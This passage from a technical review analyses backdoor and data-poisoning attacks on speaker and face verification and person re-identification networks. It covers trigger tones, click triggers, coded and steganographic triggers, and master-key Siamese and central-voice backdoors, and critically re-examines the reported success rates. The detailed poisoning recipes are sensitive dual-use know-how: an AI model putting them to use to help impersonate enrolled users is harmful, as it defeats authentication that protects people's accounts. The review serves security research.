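| d-vector, TIMIT | 63.5% | 10% | 14% | 15% | 66% |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 52.0% | 8% | 10% | 34% | 94% |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 47.3% | 7% | 9% | 12% | 56% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 45.0% | 7% | 9% | 40% | 97% |

The figures in the last two columns are too high because strangers' chances of being accepted as the victim are not independent. Some victims are hard for anyone to imitate, and twenty strangers may all fail against them. The calculation also treats the reported error rate as the false acceptance rate, but the reported rate is the average of the two kinds of error at the threshold where their sum is smallest. Even so, it is doubtful that the backdoor achieves more at these thresholds than a set of recordings of random people would.

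The backdoor might compare much better with attempts by strangers at a stricter threshold. If the system accepts only one stranger in a thousand, at least one of 20 strangers would get in about 2% of the time, and a set of tones that still succeeded 10% of the time would be a real threat. Zhai and colleagues tested only one, lenient threshold for each model, so their results don't show whether the tones would do this well.

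Some knowledge of the victim would help the attacker more than extra tones. With a recording of the victim's voice, the attacker can find the nearest group and play the right tone first. Knowing only the victim's sex might rule out about half the groups, which would double the lower estimate from 9.5% to 19%. A limit on attempts does little against an attacker who doesn't care which account they get into. At 9.5% per account, someone who tries three tones on each of ten customers has a 63% chance of getting into at least one account. To prevent this, the operator would have to count failed attempts across accounts.

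### A training speaker in the victim's place

*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks*, by Fortier and colleagues, reports that the cluster method did not work on VoxCeleb2, which has 5,994 training speakers. It gives no figures, but a failure would not be surprising. With 20 groups, each group has fewer than 30 training speakers in Zhai's TIMIT experiment but about 300 in VoxCeleb2. Training pushes speakers apart, so a single tone can hardly be close to all 300. The attacker could form smaller groups, but each additional group would require another attempt. A larger dataset therefore offers better lookalikes but makes it harder to find the right one blindly.

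Fortier and colleagues reduced each group to a single person. The attacker targets the training speaker most similar to the victim and ties a trigger to that speaker's label.

The researchers first tested the triggers on speaker identification, where the system chooses among people from its training data. The triggers were clicks from pens, keyboards and computer mice. The researchers mixed each 220-millisecond click digitally into the speech at a random position. In the basic setting, the click was about as loud as the average recording. For each click they chose 250 training speakers, or 100 in the largest experiment, added the click to a fifth of those speakers' segments, and relabelled these segments as the target's.

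A single click with a single target succeeded in 97.49% of attempts, with 0.85% of the training segments poisoned. With 50 clicks for 50 targets, the attacker had to poison 16.63% of the segments, and the success rate averaged 60% to 69%, depending on loudness. The abstract reports 95.04%, which is the rate for the best of the 50 clicks; the worst reached 45.67%. Accuracy on ordinary speech fell by about one percentage point, from 92.17%.

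In another experiment, the researchers used the same click for 20 different targets. The network output the intended target in 5.08% of attempts and one of the other 19 in 94.71%. It had learned to associate the click with all 20 people, so the click could not indicate which one the attacker wanted. Fortier and colleagues therefore need a separate click for each person.

For verification, Fortier and colleagues trained on VoxCeleb2 and enrolled 1,211 speakers from another collection, VoxCeleb1. They used a clean model to compare the enrolled speakers with the training speakers, then ran two experiments with 20 clicks each.

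In the first experiment, they reused the model from the identification test, whose 20 targets they had chosen without any victim in mind. For each target, they picked the most similar enrolled speaker as the victim. The similarities ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, and most success rates were below 20%. In the second experiment, they searched all the speakers for the 20 closest pairs, with similarities between 0.75 and 0.98, and poisoned the data for those pairs. The success rate exceeded 90% for several victims with similarities above 0.80, but remained low for others despite the resemblance.

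The product rule from the start of the section fits this pattern. Most of the variation comes from cos φ, the resemblance between target and victim. The failures at high similarity could come from cos α, if a particular click does not bring the attacker close enough to the target. This is plausible because the success of individual clicks also varied widely in the identification results.

Few enrolled speakers have such a close match in the training data, and for most the best match had a similarity between 0.50 and 0.70. Fortier and colleagues chose the 20 victims in the second experiment, 1.7% of the 1,211 enrolled speakers, because they were the easiest targets. A similarity of 0.98 is so high that some pairs might be the same person, labelled differently in the two collections, in which case the victim would not be absent from the training data.

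The attacker also needs recordings of the victim before training starts, to find the right target. This condition is demanding, and an attacker who meets it has alternatives that require no poisoning. Guo and colleagues' survey of voice attacks lists methods that convert or synthesise speech from recordings of the victim.

A simpler attack follows from the product rule. If the target and the victim sound so alike that the system would confuse them, the attacker can play a recording of the target, which is already in the training data. The backdoor only moves the attacker's voice near the target's, so the recording works without it. The trigger then helps mainly when the attacker has to speak live, for example because the system asks for a phrase chosen on the spot. In that case the clicks would have to work when played aloud in the room, but Fortier and colleagues only added them to audio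 files.

### Features written into the trigger

An attacker who relies on lookalikes is limited by who is in the training data. A trigger that describes the victim would avoid this limit if the network can learn to use the description. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) tested a similar idea on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals. The attack was designed to let an attacker choose any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the false answer while poisoning only a few images per class.

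The attacker begins with a surrogate model, an image classifier that anyone can download, and runs 25 pictures of each class through it. From the layer just before the decision the attacker takes a long list of numbers for each picture. A statistical method called linear discriminant analysis compresses the list to 30 numbers, chosen to preserve the differences between classes. The attacker then averages these numbers over the pictures of each class and converts every average into a single bit:

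$$b_i(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M_{y,i}>c_i\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *M*<sub>y,i</sub> is the average of the *i*-th number for class *y*, and *c*<sub>i</sub> is its average over all classes. The resulting 30 bits form the trigger for class *y*. In the most successful version, they appear as a grid of black and white squares in the top left corner, covering 3.8% of the image. The attacker places the grid on pictures of other things and labels those pictures class *y*.

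Similar classes receive similar codes. In a simplified four-bit version, a wolf might be 1101, a husky 1100 and a lorry 0010. When the network learns from poisoned "wolf" pictures that a 1 in the first two places goes with dog-like features, it has already learned most of the code for huskies. If the patterns were random, learning the one for wolves would not help the network with the one for huskies.

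The coded grids' advantage over random ones is largest when poisoned images are scarce. With 2,000 poisoned images, two per class, the coded grids succeeded in 80.1% of attempts and random grids in 0.1%. With 5,000, the figures were 95.5% and 2.1%. But with 8,000, the random grids reached 100% and the coded ones 95.7%. Schneider and colleagues explain that 30 bits are too few to give every class a distinct code. On a larger dataset with 6,000 classes, the coded grids succeeded in 47.31% of attempts with 12,000 poisoned images, while random grids almost never worked.

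Another experiment measured how much poisoning some classes helps the attack on others. Schneider and colleagues kept exactly one poisoned image in each of 100 classes and gradually added more poisoned images to the other 900. The attack's success rate on the 100 classes rose from negligible to over 70%. With random grids, the additional poisoned images had no effect on the 100 classes.

This is good evidence that a network can learn the parts of a code from some classes and combine them to target others, which a trigger for an unseen person would require. But the training data included all 100 target classes, with one poisoned image and well over a thousand ordinary images of each. The network only had to link a partly familiar code to a class it was trained on. For someone who enrols after training, it would have to map a new code to an embedding that matches a face absent from the training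 data.

A second difficulty would be precision. If 30 bits cannot fully separate 1,000 kinds of object, they will hardly separate thousands of faces, which differ much less from one another. A coarse code would lead to a region the victim shares with many other people, so the attacker would again depend on the victim being close enough. A longer code would require more poisoned samples, according to Schneider and colleagues.

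### Triggers computed from a picture of the target

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack With Dynamic Triggers Against Person Re-Identification*, tested a code on people absent from the training data. Person re-identification matches pictures of pedestrians from different cameras, mostly by body and clothing. The system ranks the pictures in its gallery by their similarity to a query picture. As in face recognition, it is used on people who were not in the training data. It has no match threshold, so the researchers counted an attack as successful if the target appeared among the first ten results.

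The attacker needs one reference picture of the target. A network extracts its features and reduces them to a 128-bit code. A second network hides the code in the attacker's picture by changing the pixels too slightly for the eye to notice, a technique known as steganography. While the trigger is being prepared, a decoder learns to recover the code from the altered picture, which ensures that the picture contains it. The attacker trains these networks separately and needs no access to the model under attack.

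To plant the backdoor, Sun and colleagues numbered the people in the training data. They hid the codes of odd-numbered people in pictures of even-numbered people and labeled those pictures as the odd-numbered people. This was meant to teach the model a general rule that the hidden code overrides the visible person. To target someone new, the attacker computes a code from a reference picture of that person. Sun and colleagues call this scenario "all-to-unknown".

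Sun and colleagues' main dataset, Market-1501, has 751 people for training and 750 others for testing. With 38.8% of the training data poisoned, 91.86% of the attacks succeeded, and with 75% poisoned, 96.94% did. On clean pictures, the right person still appeared in the first ten results at least 96.73% of the time. They also report high success rates for other models and a second dataset, at poison rates of around 37.5%. An attacker could reach such high poison rates by publishing a whole dataset, but not by adding a few pictures to someone else's.

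A random ranking would include a given person at most 1.3% of the time, because ten results can show at most ten of the 750 people. When Sun and colleagues replaced the code with random noise, the success rate was 0.83%. When they instead skipped the step that reduces the features to 128 bits and added the raw features to the pixels, the rate was 12.7%.

It is much less clear what the high success rates mean for an ordinary victim, because the paper's formal definition of success has the trigger in both pictures. In the notation used earlier for the kinds of backdoor, the two conditions are:

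$$\begin{aligned}
\text{as Sun and colleagues define it:}\quad & \operatorname{rank}\bigl(f(x_a\oplus t_v),\,f(x_v\oplus t_v)\bigr)\le 10\\
\text{for a victim with a normal record:}\quad & \operatorname{rank}\bigl(f(x_a\oplus t_v),\,f(x_v)\bigr)\le 10
\end{aligned}$$

Under the first condition, the model can succeed by treating any two pictures with the same hidden code as pictures of the same person, without using any information the code contains about the target. The attacker would have to alter the target's pictures in the gallery, and the attack would resemble an all-to-one backdoor with an exchangeable trigger. The paper also describes the backdoored model as retrieving pictures that carry the trigger. However, the scoring procedure only checks whether one of the ten results shows the target, which would be compatible with an unaltered gallery.

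The random-noise test seems to show that the code has to describe the target, but this depends on how the researchers drew the noise. If they drew different noise for each picture, the query and gallery pictures no longer shared a code, and the attack would fail whether or not the code had to describe the target.

Sun and colleagues add to the doubt by naming MD5 as the hash function that produces the 128 bits. MD5 is a checksum designed to give completely different outputs for two almost identical inputs, so its code could label a target but could not preserve any likeness. They also describe training the hashing network with losses that group pictures of the same person, which would make sense if a learned layer produced the code instead. Repeating the experiment with an unaltered gallery would settle the matter.

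The evidence that the trigger hides a person is stronger. An attacker who wants to hide only needs to keep pictures of their true identity out of the results, and the definition compares the altered query with ordinary gallery pictures. On one widely used model, the right person appeared in the first ten results for only 1.07% of the altered queries. Hiding is easier than impersonation because any large enough change in the embedding is enough.

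Later work on re-identification has turned to physical triggers. *DiffPhysBA* (2024) uses an object that a person carries, and again tests on pedestrians absent from the training data. The model is meant to identify anyone carrying the object as the same target person. The object is easier to use in front of a camera than a hidden code, but unlike the code, it contains no information about the victim, so the attacker cannot target someone else by computing a new trigger from a photograph.

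## Comparison networks trained to accept one person as everyone

In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni trained a Siamese network to output "same person" whenever one of its two images shows a particular face, whoever is in the other image. The owner of that face can then claim to be any user, including people who enrol long after training. Unlike an attacker with a victim-specific trigger, the owner doesn't need to know anything about the victim or keep guessing. The face is the trigger, so the owner doesn't have to wear or carry anything in front of the camera.

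### Teaching the network an exception

Write *F*(*x*, *y*) for the network's decision on two images, where 1 means "same person" and 0 means "different people". Let id(*x*) be the person shown in image *x*, and *m* the owner of the master face. The attacker wants the network to follow this rule:

$$F(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{id}(x)=\mathrm{id}(y)\\ 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{id}(x)=m \text{ or } \mathrm{id}(y)=m\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

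The middle line is the backdoor. Without it, the rule describes ordinary face verification.

The training data consist of *n* pairs of images, each with a label ℓ for "same" or "different". In a share α of the pairs, the attacker replaces one image with a photograph of the owner, written *x*<sup>m</sup>, and sets the label to "same":

$$D_\alpha=\{(x_i,y_i,\ell_i)\}_{i=1}^{(1-\alpha)n}\;\cup\;\{(x^m_i,y_i,1)\}_{i=(1-\alpha)n+1}^{n}$$

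With 100,000 pairs and a poison rate of 0.01, the attacker alters 1,000 pairs. If there are ten photographs of the owner, each appears in about 100 of these, next to a different face each time. The other face keeps changing while the label stays the same, so the network can reduce its training errors by ignoring the other face. A rule that ignores the victim's face should also work on victims who were not in the training data, an advantage that attacks based on lookalikes lack.

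A fixed cosine comparison could not follow such a rule. Suppose the owner's photographs have the embedding (0, −5), and three users have enrolled at (3, 4), (12, 5) and (−3, 4). The owner's similarities with them are −0.8, −0.38 and −0.8, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 rejects the owner as all three. A comparison with trainable weights can learn to add a bonus to the score when one of the embeddings points in nearly the same direction as the owner's. A bonus of 1.2 raises the score with the second user to 0.82, above the threshold, but raises the other two only to 0.4. A bonus of 2 lets the owner in as all three. Scores among the three users don't change, because none of their embeddings points in nearly the same direction as the owner's.

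Real comparison layers contain no separate bonus, but the example shows how they can treat one face as an exception without changing how they compare other faces. It also suggests that someone who looks very like the owner would receive some of the bonus, so the attack may let the owner's relatives pass as anyone too.

### Results on new victims

Guo, Tondi and Barni trained their networks on VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs. They tested the networks on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and on YouTube Faces (YTF), a set of video frames. Because the collections overlap, they first removed 564 people from the training data. They repeated the attack with three different owners, using ten photographs of each for training and three others for the test. The test therefore used victims who were absent from the training data and new photographs of owners who were in it.

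On LFW, a clean network accepted the owners' claims in 0.6–1.8% of single attempts. Poisoning raised the rate to 56–79% at a poison rate of 0.01 and to 85–98% at 0.03. A clean network has not been trained to favor the owners, so its figures are effectively its false acceptance rate for these three faces.

The clean network classified 94.51% of ordinary pairs correctly, and the backdoored networks 93.1% to 94.4%. In the worst case, errors rose by about a quarter, from about 5.5% to 6.9% of pairs. A customer who had only the backdoored network would have no reason to find its accuracy suspicious. However, even the clean network was considerably less accurate than the best extractors of its time. Deng and colleagues had reported more than 99.5% on LFW three years earlier. The experiment does not show whether a more accurate comparison network would learn the exception as easily.

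Three attempts raised the success rate at a poison rate of 0.01 to between 84% and 86%. That is less than one might expect. If attempts were independent, even the lowest single-attempt rate would have led to:

$$1-(1-0.56)^3\approx 0.91$$

The attempts must therefore fail on some of the same victims. Even so, a limit of three attempts offers little protection against this attack, although it would probably cut the success rate of Zhai and colleagues' 20 tones to about 10%.

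At a poison rate of 0.01, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time only on YTF, and only when the attacker had three attempts. Some summaries of the attack give a success rate above 90% at this poison rate, which is wrong for LFW even with three attempts. On LFW, single attempts reached 90% only at the higher poison rate, and not in every case.

A stricter threshold may also help less than it does against lookalikes. Training gives poisoned pairs the same label as genuine ones, which pushes the owner's scores as high as a genuine user's. If training succeeds, any threshold that admits genuine users will also admit the owner. This argument is based on the training objective, and confirming it would require measuring success rates at several thresholds.

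The key is less useful, and easier to notice, in a system that searches a whole database. At a door with 500 enrolled people, a genuine employee should match one record. If the owner matches 56% to 79% of the records, the search returns roughly 280 to 395 names. The owner also has a reason not to enrol as a normal user, because the rule works in both directions. Other people would match the owner's record, and somebody would probably report it.

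### Where the backdoor sits

Guo, Tondi and Barni froze the part of the network that extracts features from each face and used the poisoned pairs to train only the fully connected layers that compare those features. Every photograph, including the owner's, therefore has the same embedding as it would in a clean system.

The attack is severely limited because it changes only the comparison layers, not the embeddings. If someone removes those layers and compares the embeddings by cosine similarity instead, the system makes the same decisions as a clean one and treats the owner as an ordinary stranger. The glasses backdoor that Chen, Liu and colleagues planted by retraining only a network's last layer has the same weakness.

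Many face recognition systems have no trained comparison network for an attacker to poison. When Le Roux and colleagues tried to plant master keys in large-margin feature extractors, the success rate never exceeded 15.2%. This is consistent with the high rates on the Siamese network, because their attack could not train the comparison to make an exception and had to move a face close to many others at once.

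An attacker could also train the extractor on the poisoned pairs, and the backdoor might then partly survive a switch to cosine similarity. The experiment with the frozen extractor did not test this.

### Why control of the pairs matters

The attacker in this study designs and trains the network and prepares all the data, but controlling the pairs and their labels would be enough to poison it. A developer who downloads a poisoned list of labelled pairs could train the backdoor into a network without the attacker taking part in the training.

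The attack is harder if the developer downloads photographs sorted by person and forms the pairs later. The attacker could add the owner's photographs to many people's folders. When the developer draws two images from one of these folders, the pair may show the owner and that person with the label "same". But the developer also forms pairs labelled "different" by drawing from two different folders, so the owner's photographs appear beside other people with that label too. If half of all pairs carry each label, the owner's face appears with "same" and "different" about equally often, which gives the network little basis for associating it with either.

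This is reasoning about how developers form pairs, not an experimental result for faces. An experiment with voices comes close to testing it.

### A universal voice

Zhao, Du and colleagues presented *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* at the Interspeech conference in 2022. They wanted one attacker's voice to pass as any enrolled speaker, and built their poisoned pairs in much the same way. If *x* is a recording of the attacker and *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> are recordings of another person, the network should treat (*y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>), (*x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>) and (*x*, *y*<sub>2</sub>) all as pairs from one speaker.

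The speaker system differs from the face system in the most important part, the comparison, although the title suggests a close counterpart to the face attack. The two copies of the speaker network only produce embeddings of 256 numbers each, which the system compares by cosine similarity. It has no comparison layers that could learn the exception, so the backdoor has to be in the extractor.

The extractor is a d-vector network trained with a loss called GE2E. Each training batch contains several recordings from each of *N* speakers. The loss uses the average embedding of each speaker, called the centroid, and rewards the network for placing every recording close to its own speaker's centroid and far from the others. For recording *i* of speaker *j*, let *S*<sub>ji,k</sub> be its scaled cosine similarity with the centroid of speaker *k*. As Zhao and colleagues write it, the loss for that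 recording is:

$$\ell_{ji}=\log\sum_{k\ne j}\exp(S_{ji,k})-S_{ji,j}$$

They tested two ways of poisoning this training. The "Inner" method replaces one recording of several speakers with a recording of the attacker and leaves the loss alone. The "Outer" method first computes the centroids from clean recordings. It then inserts the attacker's recordings into selected batches and adds a term to the loss:

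$$\ell^{\text{poisoned}}_{ji}=\ell_{ji}-\sum_{l=1}^{N}S(x_l,c_l)$$

Here *x*<sub>l</sub> is a recording of the attacker and *c*<sub>l</sub> is the centroid of speaker *l*. Training lowers the loss, so the new term pushes the network to make the attacker similar to every speaker in the batch.

The Inner method creates the conflict described for photographs in folders. Training pulls a recording that stands in for speaker A towards A and pushes it away from B, and does the reverse to a recording that stands in for B. If the two recordings have nearly the same embedding, these effects mostly cancel out. The Outer method adds a term that contains only the pull.

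Zhao and colleagues also varied which recordings of the attacker they used, either drawing them at random, keeping a fixed set, or copying a single recording several times. They trained on TIMIT and on 1,000 speakers from VoxCeleb1, and for the test they enrolled people who were not in the training data.

| Attacker's recordings | Method | TIMIT, equal error rate | TIMIT, success | VoxCeleb1, equal error rate | VoxCeleb1, success |
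|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Inner | 5.6% | 36.1% | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Fixed set | Inner | 5.6% | 17.1% | 15.8% | 15.5% |
| One, copied | Inner | 5.6% | 10.2% | 15.3% | 16.2% |
| Random | Outer | 4.6% | 91.0% | 13.9% | 74.8% |
| Fixed set | Outer | 4.5% | 92.0% | 14.4% | 87.4% |
| One, copied | Outer | 4.8% | 87.8% | 14.3% | 83.1% |

The Outer method succeeded far more often than the Inner method in every comparison, with lower error rates on ordinary speech, and it still worked well at a poison rate of 0.01. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from the added loss term, which only someone who controls training can use. The Inner method, whose success rate never reached 40%, is closer to what a data supplier could do by filing the attacker's recordings under other people's names.

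Random recordings did best under the Inner method on both datasets. This may be because the embeddings of different recordings of the attacker can move towards different speakers, whereas copies of one recording always share a single embedding.

### How much the voice results prove

The success rates should be discounted somewhat, because Zhao and colleagues attacked with the same ten recordings they had used in training and counted an attack as successful if the system accepted any of them. The face study used new photographs and also reported results for single attempts. For the fixed set and the copied recording, the attacker plans to play the exact recordings used in training, so reusing them is part of the design. But the random selection is meant to work with anything the attacker says, and testing that would require new recordings.

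The study's baseline figures also probably come from Zhai and colleagues' experiment. For a clean model, the study gives equal error rates of 4.3% on TIMIT and 12.0% on VoxCeleb, with attack success rates of 2.5% and 4.0%. All four figures are identical to those for Zhai and colleagues' clean d-vector model. A new model would be unlikely to match all four, especially since Zhai and colleagues used a smaller sample of VoxCeleb. Their success rates are for 20 tones, so if the figures do come from their experiment, they don't show how often the attacker's voice would pass on a clean model.

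The equal error rate gives a rough substitute. At that threshold, a clean model accepts about 4% of strangers on TIMIT and 12% on VoxCeleb in a single attempt. Ten attempts raise these rates. If the ten were independent, they would reach:

$$1-(1-0.043)^{10}\approx 0.36,\qquad 1-(1-0.12)^{10}\approx 0.72$$

Ten recordings of one voice are far from independent, so the true baseline should be well below these figures. On VoxCeleb, it could still explain a sizeable part of the 74.8% for random recordings.

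Using copies of one recording avoids most of this difficulty, because all ten copies produce the same embedding and the extra attempts make no difference. The success rates of 87.8% and 83.1% are therefore effectively single-attempt rates, compared with roughly 4% and 12% for a stranger. They are the study's strongest evidence that a poisoned extractor can bring one recording close to the voices of most new speakers, at least at a lenient threshold.

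| | Master Key (faces) | Universal Identity (voices) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the two samples | Learned layers | Cosine similarity |
| Part that holds the backdoor | Comparison layers | Extractor |
| Attacker's control in the study | Full control of training | Full control of training |
| Change to the loss | None needed | Needed for high success |
| Victims in the test | Unseen | Unseen |
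| Attacker's samples in the test | New photographs | Recordings used in training |
| Attempts counted | One or three | Ten |

The tests of the voice attack are weaker, but the attack applies to the more common kind of system. The attacker also has to get the right recording to the system. A fixed recording fails if the system asks the caller to read out a phrase chosen on the spot, unless the backdoor also works on new speech. *MASTERKEY*, by Guo and colleagues, also targeted arbitrary enrolled users and extended the tests to sound played in a room and sent over telephone lines.

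## One voice or face close to everyone in an embedding space

Cosine similarity has no trained parameters, so unlike a comparison network, it can't learn to treat one face as an exception. In a system that uses it, a master key works only if its embedding lies close to the embeddings of most users. Geometry limits how many people a single embedding can be close to, whether or not the extractor is poisoned.

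### How many people one embedding can match

The limits that follow are an original derivation from elementary vector geometry, not a result from the attack papers.

Take two people first. If a trigger's embedding has a similarity of at least *s* with both, the angle between the two people is at most twice the angle whose cosine is *s*. The double-angle formula then gives:

$$\cos(v_1,v_2)\ge 2s^2-1$$

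For *s* = 0.9, the two people must have a similarity of at least 0.62 with each other. In the earlier example with users at (3, 4), (12, 5) and (−3, 4) and a threshold of 0.7, the embedding (4, 3) matched the first two users but not the third. The formula shows that no embedding could match all three, because the second and third users have a similarity of −0.25, which limits any embedding to a similarity of about 0.61 with both.

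Suppose all the users' embeddings are perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the trigger's similarities with them add up to at most 1. Each match at threshold *t* adds at least *t*² to this sum, so the trigger can match at most 1/*t*² people, which is 11 people at a threshold of 0.3. Embeddings of 512 numbers allow up to 512 users with perpendicular embeddings, and the trigger could match at most 11 of them, or about 2%.

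Real embeddings are not exactly perpendicular, but a similar limit holds for any arrangement. Let *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>n</sub> be the users' embeddings and *e* the trigger's, all scaled to length 1. The trigger's average similarity with the users cannot exceed the length of their average embedding, and the square of that length is the average similarity over all pairs of users. Therefore, if the trigger's average similarity is positive:

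$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\cos(e,v_i)\Bigr)^2\le\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

If there are many users and every pair has the same similarity *m*, the right-hand side is about *m*. The best trigger then points in the direction of the average embedding, which gives it a similarity of about √*m* to each user.

| Threshold | Lowest similarity between two people who both match | Most perpendicular people who can match | Lowest average similarity in a large group who all match |
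|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.82 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.81 |

A master key therefore needs a crowded embedding space, but not one so crowded that the system stops working. If every pair of strangers has a similarity of *m*, a trigger at the centre has a higher similarity, √*m*, with each of them. When *m* is 0.6 and the match threshold *t* is 0.75, strangers don't match each other, but the trigger scores 0.77 with all of them and passes. The strangers are 53 degrees apart but only 39 degrees from the centre. A master key can exist while ordinary strangers still fail to match if their average similarity is between *t*² and *t*.

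Training for open-set recognition works against crowding. This is consistent with Terhörst and colleagues, who expect that master faces would match a negligible share of people if the embedding space separated people perfectly. Nazari and colleagues likewise note that an attacker needs more images to cover most of a group when the extractor is more advanced.

### Voices that match many people without poisoning

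Embeddings may be more crowded in speaker models than in face models. In *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022), Marras, Korus and colleagues looked for master voices on clean models. They started with an ordinary recording and changed it step by step to raise its average similarity with a sample of speakers, the quantity that the formula limits. When tested on other speakers, at a threshold that lets through 1% of impostors, the master voices matched 69% of women and 38% of men on average.

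Marras and colleagues searched separately for women and men, which makes geometric sense because voices in a smaller, more similar group are closer to the group's centre. They attribute the difference in success rates between the sexes to an accidental bias in the models. If the models place women's voices closer together than men's, one recording can match more women, but the success rates alone don't prove that this explains the difference.

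An attack on a speaker model may thus have a high success rate even without poisoning. Published master faces hardly work on newer face extractors, so almost any substantial success against those extractors would have to come from the poisoning.

### How MASTERKEY builds a central voice

In the MASTERKEY attack, Guo and colleagues use one synthetic voice against every user. They reason that a voice close to most speakers in a large collection should also match most newcomers. The attacker has no recordings of the victims and no access to the target model.

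The attacker runs the collection through a surrogate model, averages each speaker's embeddings and looks for the point with the smallest average distance to all these averages. If *c*<sub>j</sub> is the average embedding of speaker *j* and there are *T* speakers, the trigger's embedding is:

$$e_p=\arg\min_e\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\lVert e-c_j\rVert_2$$

The central embedding is a list of numbers, so the attacker uses a generative network to turn it into speech. The network combines the embedding with the words from a recording of a chosen sentence, producing an ordinary sentence in a voice that belongs to nobody. The attacker adds this clip to the recordings of every speaker in the collection, labeled as that speaker.

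Guo and colleagues identify two conflicts that arise when a model trains on this data, and call the first "uncertain labels". It resembles the conflict in Zhao and colleagues' Inner method, in which training pulls the trigger towards every speaker while pushing the speakers apart.

The second conflict concerns the speakers' averages. One of the losses in the study, TE2E, compares a recording with the average embedding of several recordings from one speaker. Some of those recordings are now copies of the trigger. If *N* of the *M* recordings are poisoned, the average for speaker *k* becomes:

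$$c_k^*=\frac{1}{M}\Bigl(\sum_{m=1}^{M-N}e_{k,m}+N\,e_p\Bigr)$$

Suppose 3 of a speaker's 20 recordings are poisoned. The genuine recordings have the embedding (1, 0), and the trigger has the embedding (0, 1). The poisoned recordings move the speaker's average embedding from (1, 0) to (0.85, 0.15). The average's cosine similarity to the genuine recordings is still 0.98, but its similarity to the trigger rises from 0 to 0.17. The model therefore learns to place the speaker's genuine recordings near an average that is closer to the trigger than before.

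Guo and colleagues treat this drift as damage to the model's normal function, and they choose a central trigger partly to limit it. But the attack may also depend on the drift. If the speakers' embeddings start out too far apart for any single embedding to match them all, no trigger can work unless they move closer together. The poisoned data could have this effect, since every speaker's average drifts towards the same voice.

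### Results on 310 unseen speakers

Guo and colleagues downloaded six pretrained speaker models and trained them further on poisoned speech. They set aside 310 people, a fifth of the speakers in TIMIT and LibriSpeech, and enrolled them only after the poisoning. In the main experiment, the trigger made up 15% of each training speaker's audio. They ran the training once with TE2E and once with a classification loss.

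| Model | Success, clean | Success, TE2E | Success, classification | Equal error rate, clean | Equal error rate, TE2E | Equal error rate, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4.75% | 5.67% | 10.6% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5% | 100% | 9.37% | 8.46% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.68% | 78.3% | 75.5% | 6.37% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 7.83% | 6.8% | 9.1% |
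| AERT | 0% | 77.8% | 72.1% | 11.3% | 7.5% | 16.6% |
| ECAPA | 64.1% | 79.6% | 70.7% | 5.56% | 9.63% | 12.4% |

Success ranged from 72% to 100% with TE2E and from 71% to 100% with the classification loss. The abstract's figure of 100% at a 15% poison rate applies to D-Vector, and to VGG-M with one of the two losses. The 16,430 enrolled speakers in the abstract are the same 310 people enrolled in each of 53 poisoned models.

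The error rate on ordinary speech rose in three models and fell in the other three with TE2E. It rose in all six with the classification loss, and more than doubled in ECAPA. A developer who compared the model before and after training would probably notice the increase.

The trigger also worked on two of the clean models, with success rates of 52.2% on VGG-M and 64.1% on ECAPA. Poisoning raised ECAPA's rate by only 16 or 7 percentage points, depending on the loss. On the other four models, the trigger almost never worked before poisoning. The clean models in the table were downloaded and not trained further. A fairer baseline would be a model trained further on the same speech without the trigger, because the extra training alone might change how close its embeddings are to the centre.

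For comparison, Guo and colleagues also tested D-Vector with a single tone added to every speaker's recordings. The tone never succeeded on TIMIT. It succeeded every time on LibriSpeech, but the equal error rate rose to 23.5%, from 7.8% for the clean model. The central voice succeeded every time on both TIMIT and LibriSpeech, with equal error rates of 6.7% and 8.1%. Using a central, speech-like trigger therefore seems to greatly reduce the damage the poisoning does.

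The trigger's success depends more on the voice than on the words spoken. Five different trigger sentences succeeded in 98.4% to 100% of cases on D-Vector. When Guo and colleagues poisoned a model with one sentence and attacked it with others in the same voice, the median similarity with the enrolled speakers was still about 0.8. This gives MASTERKEY an advantage over Zhao and colleagues' universal voice, for which the strongest evidence came from replaying a recording used in training. Guo and colleagues also tested their trigger through loudspeakers and over telephone calls.

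### Less poison and fewer speakers

The attack needed much more poisoned data on some models than on others. On D-Vector, attack success fell from 100% at a poison rate of 15% to zero below 9%. On ResNet-50 and AERT, it started near 80% and was still around 40% at a poison rate of 1%.

The trigger succeeded against 52.2% of speakers on the clean VGG-M model. On the poisoned model, success stayed between 43% and 87.5% as the poison rate fell, so the lower of these rates are not evidence of a backdoor. Guo and colleagues report success above 40% in three of four models at a 1% poison rate, but one of the three is VGG-M, so the poisoning clearly contributed in only two.

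The main experiment also poisoned recordings from every speaker in the training data. When fewer than 75% of speakers had recordings with the trigger, success on D-Vector fell to zero. The attack worked better on the other models at these lower shares. The researchers note that similarity for VGG-M and ResNet-50 stayed above 0.5 in almost all cases, but their threshold for success was 0.75.

These requirements limit who could carry out the attack. Someone who contributes a few recordings to a public collection cannot put the same voice under every speaker's name. To match the main experiment, the attacker would have to publish the whole collection, or at least prepare the version that the developer downloads. MASTERKEY needs nearly complete control over the data, though none over the training process.

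### What the fixed threshold hides

Guo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the similarity exceeded 0.75, regardless of the model. But similarity scores fall in different ranges on different models, and training can shift the range, so a threshold that rejects almost all strangers on one model may accept many of them on another.

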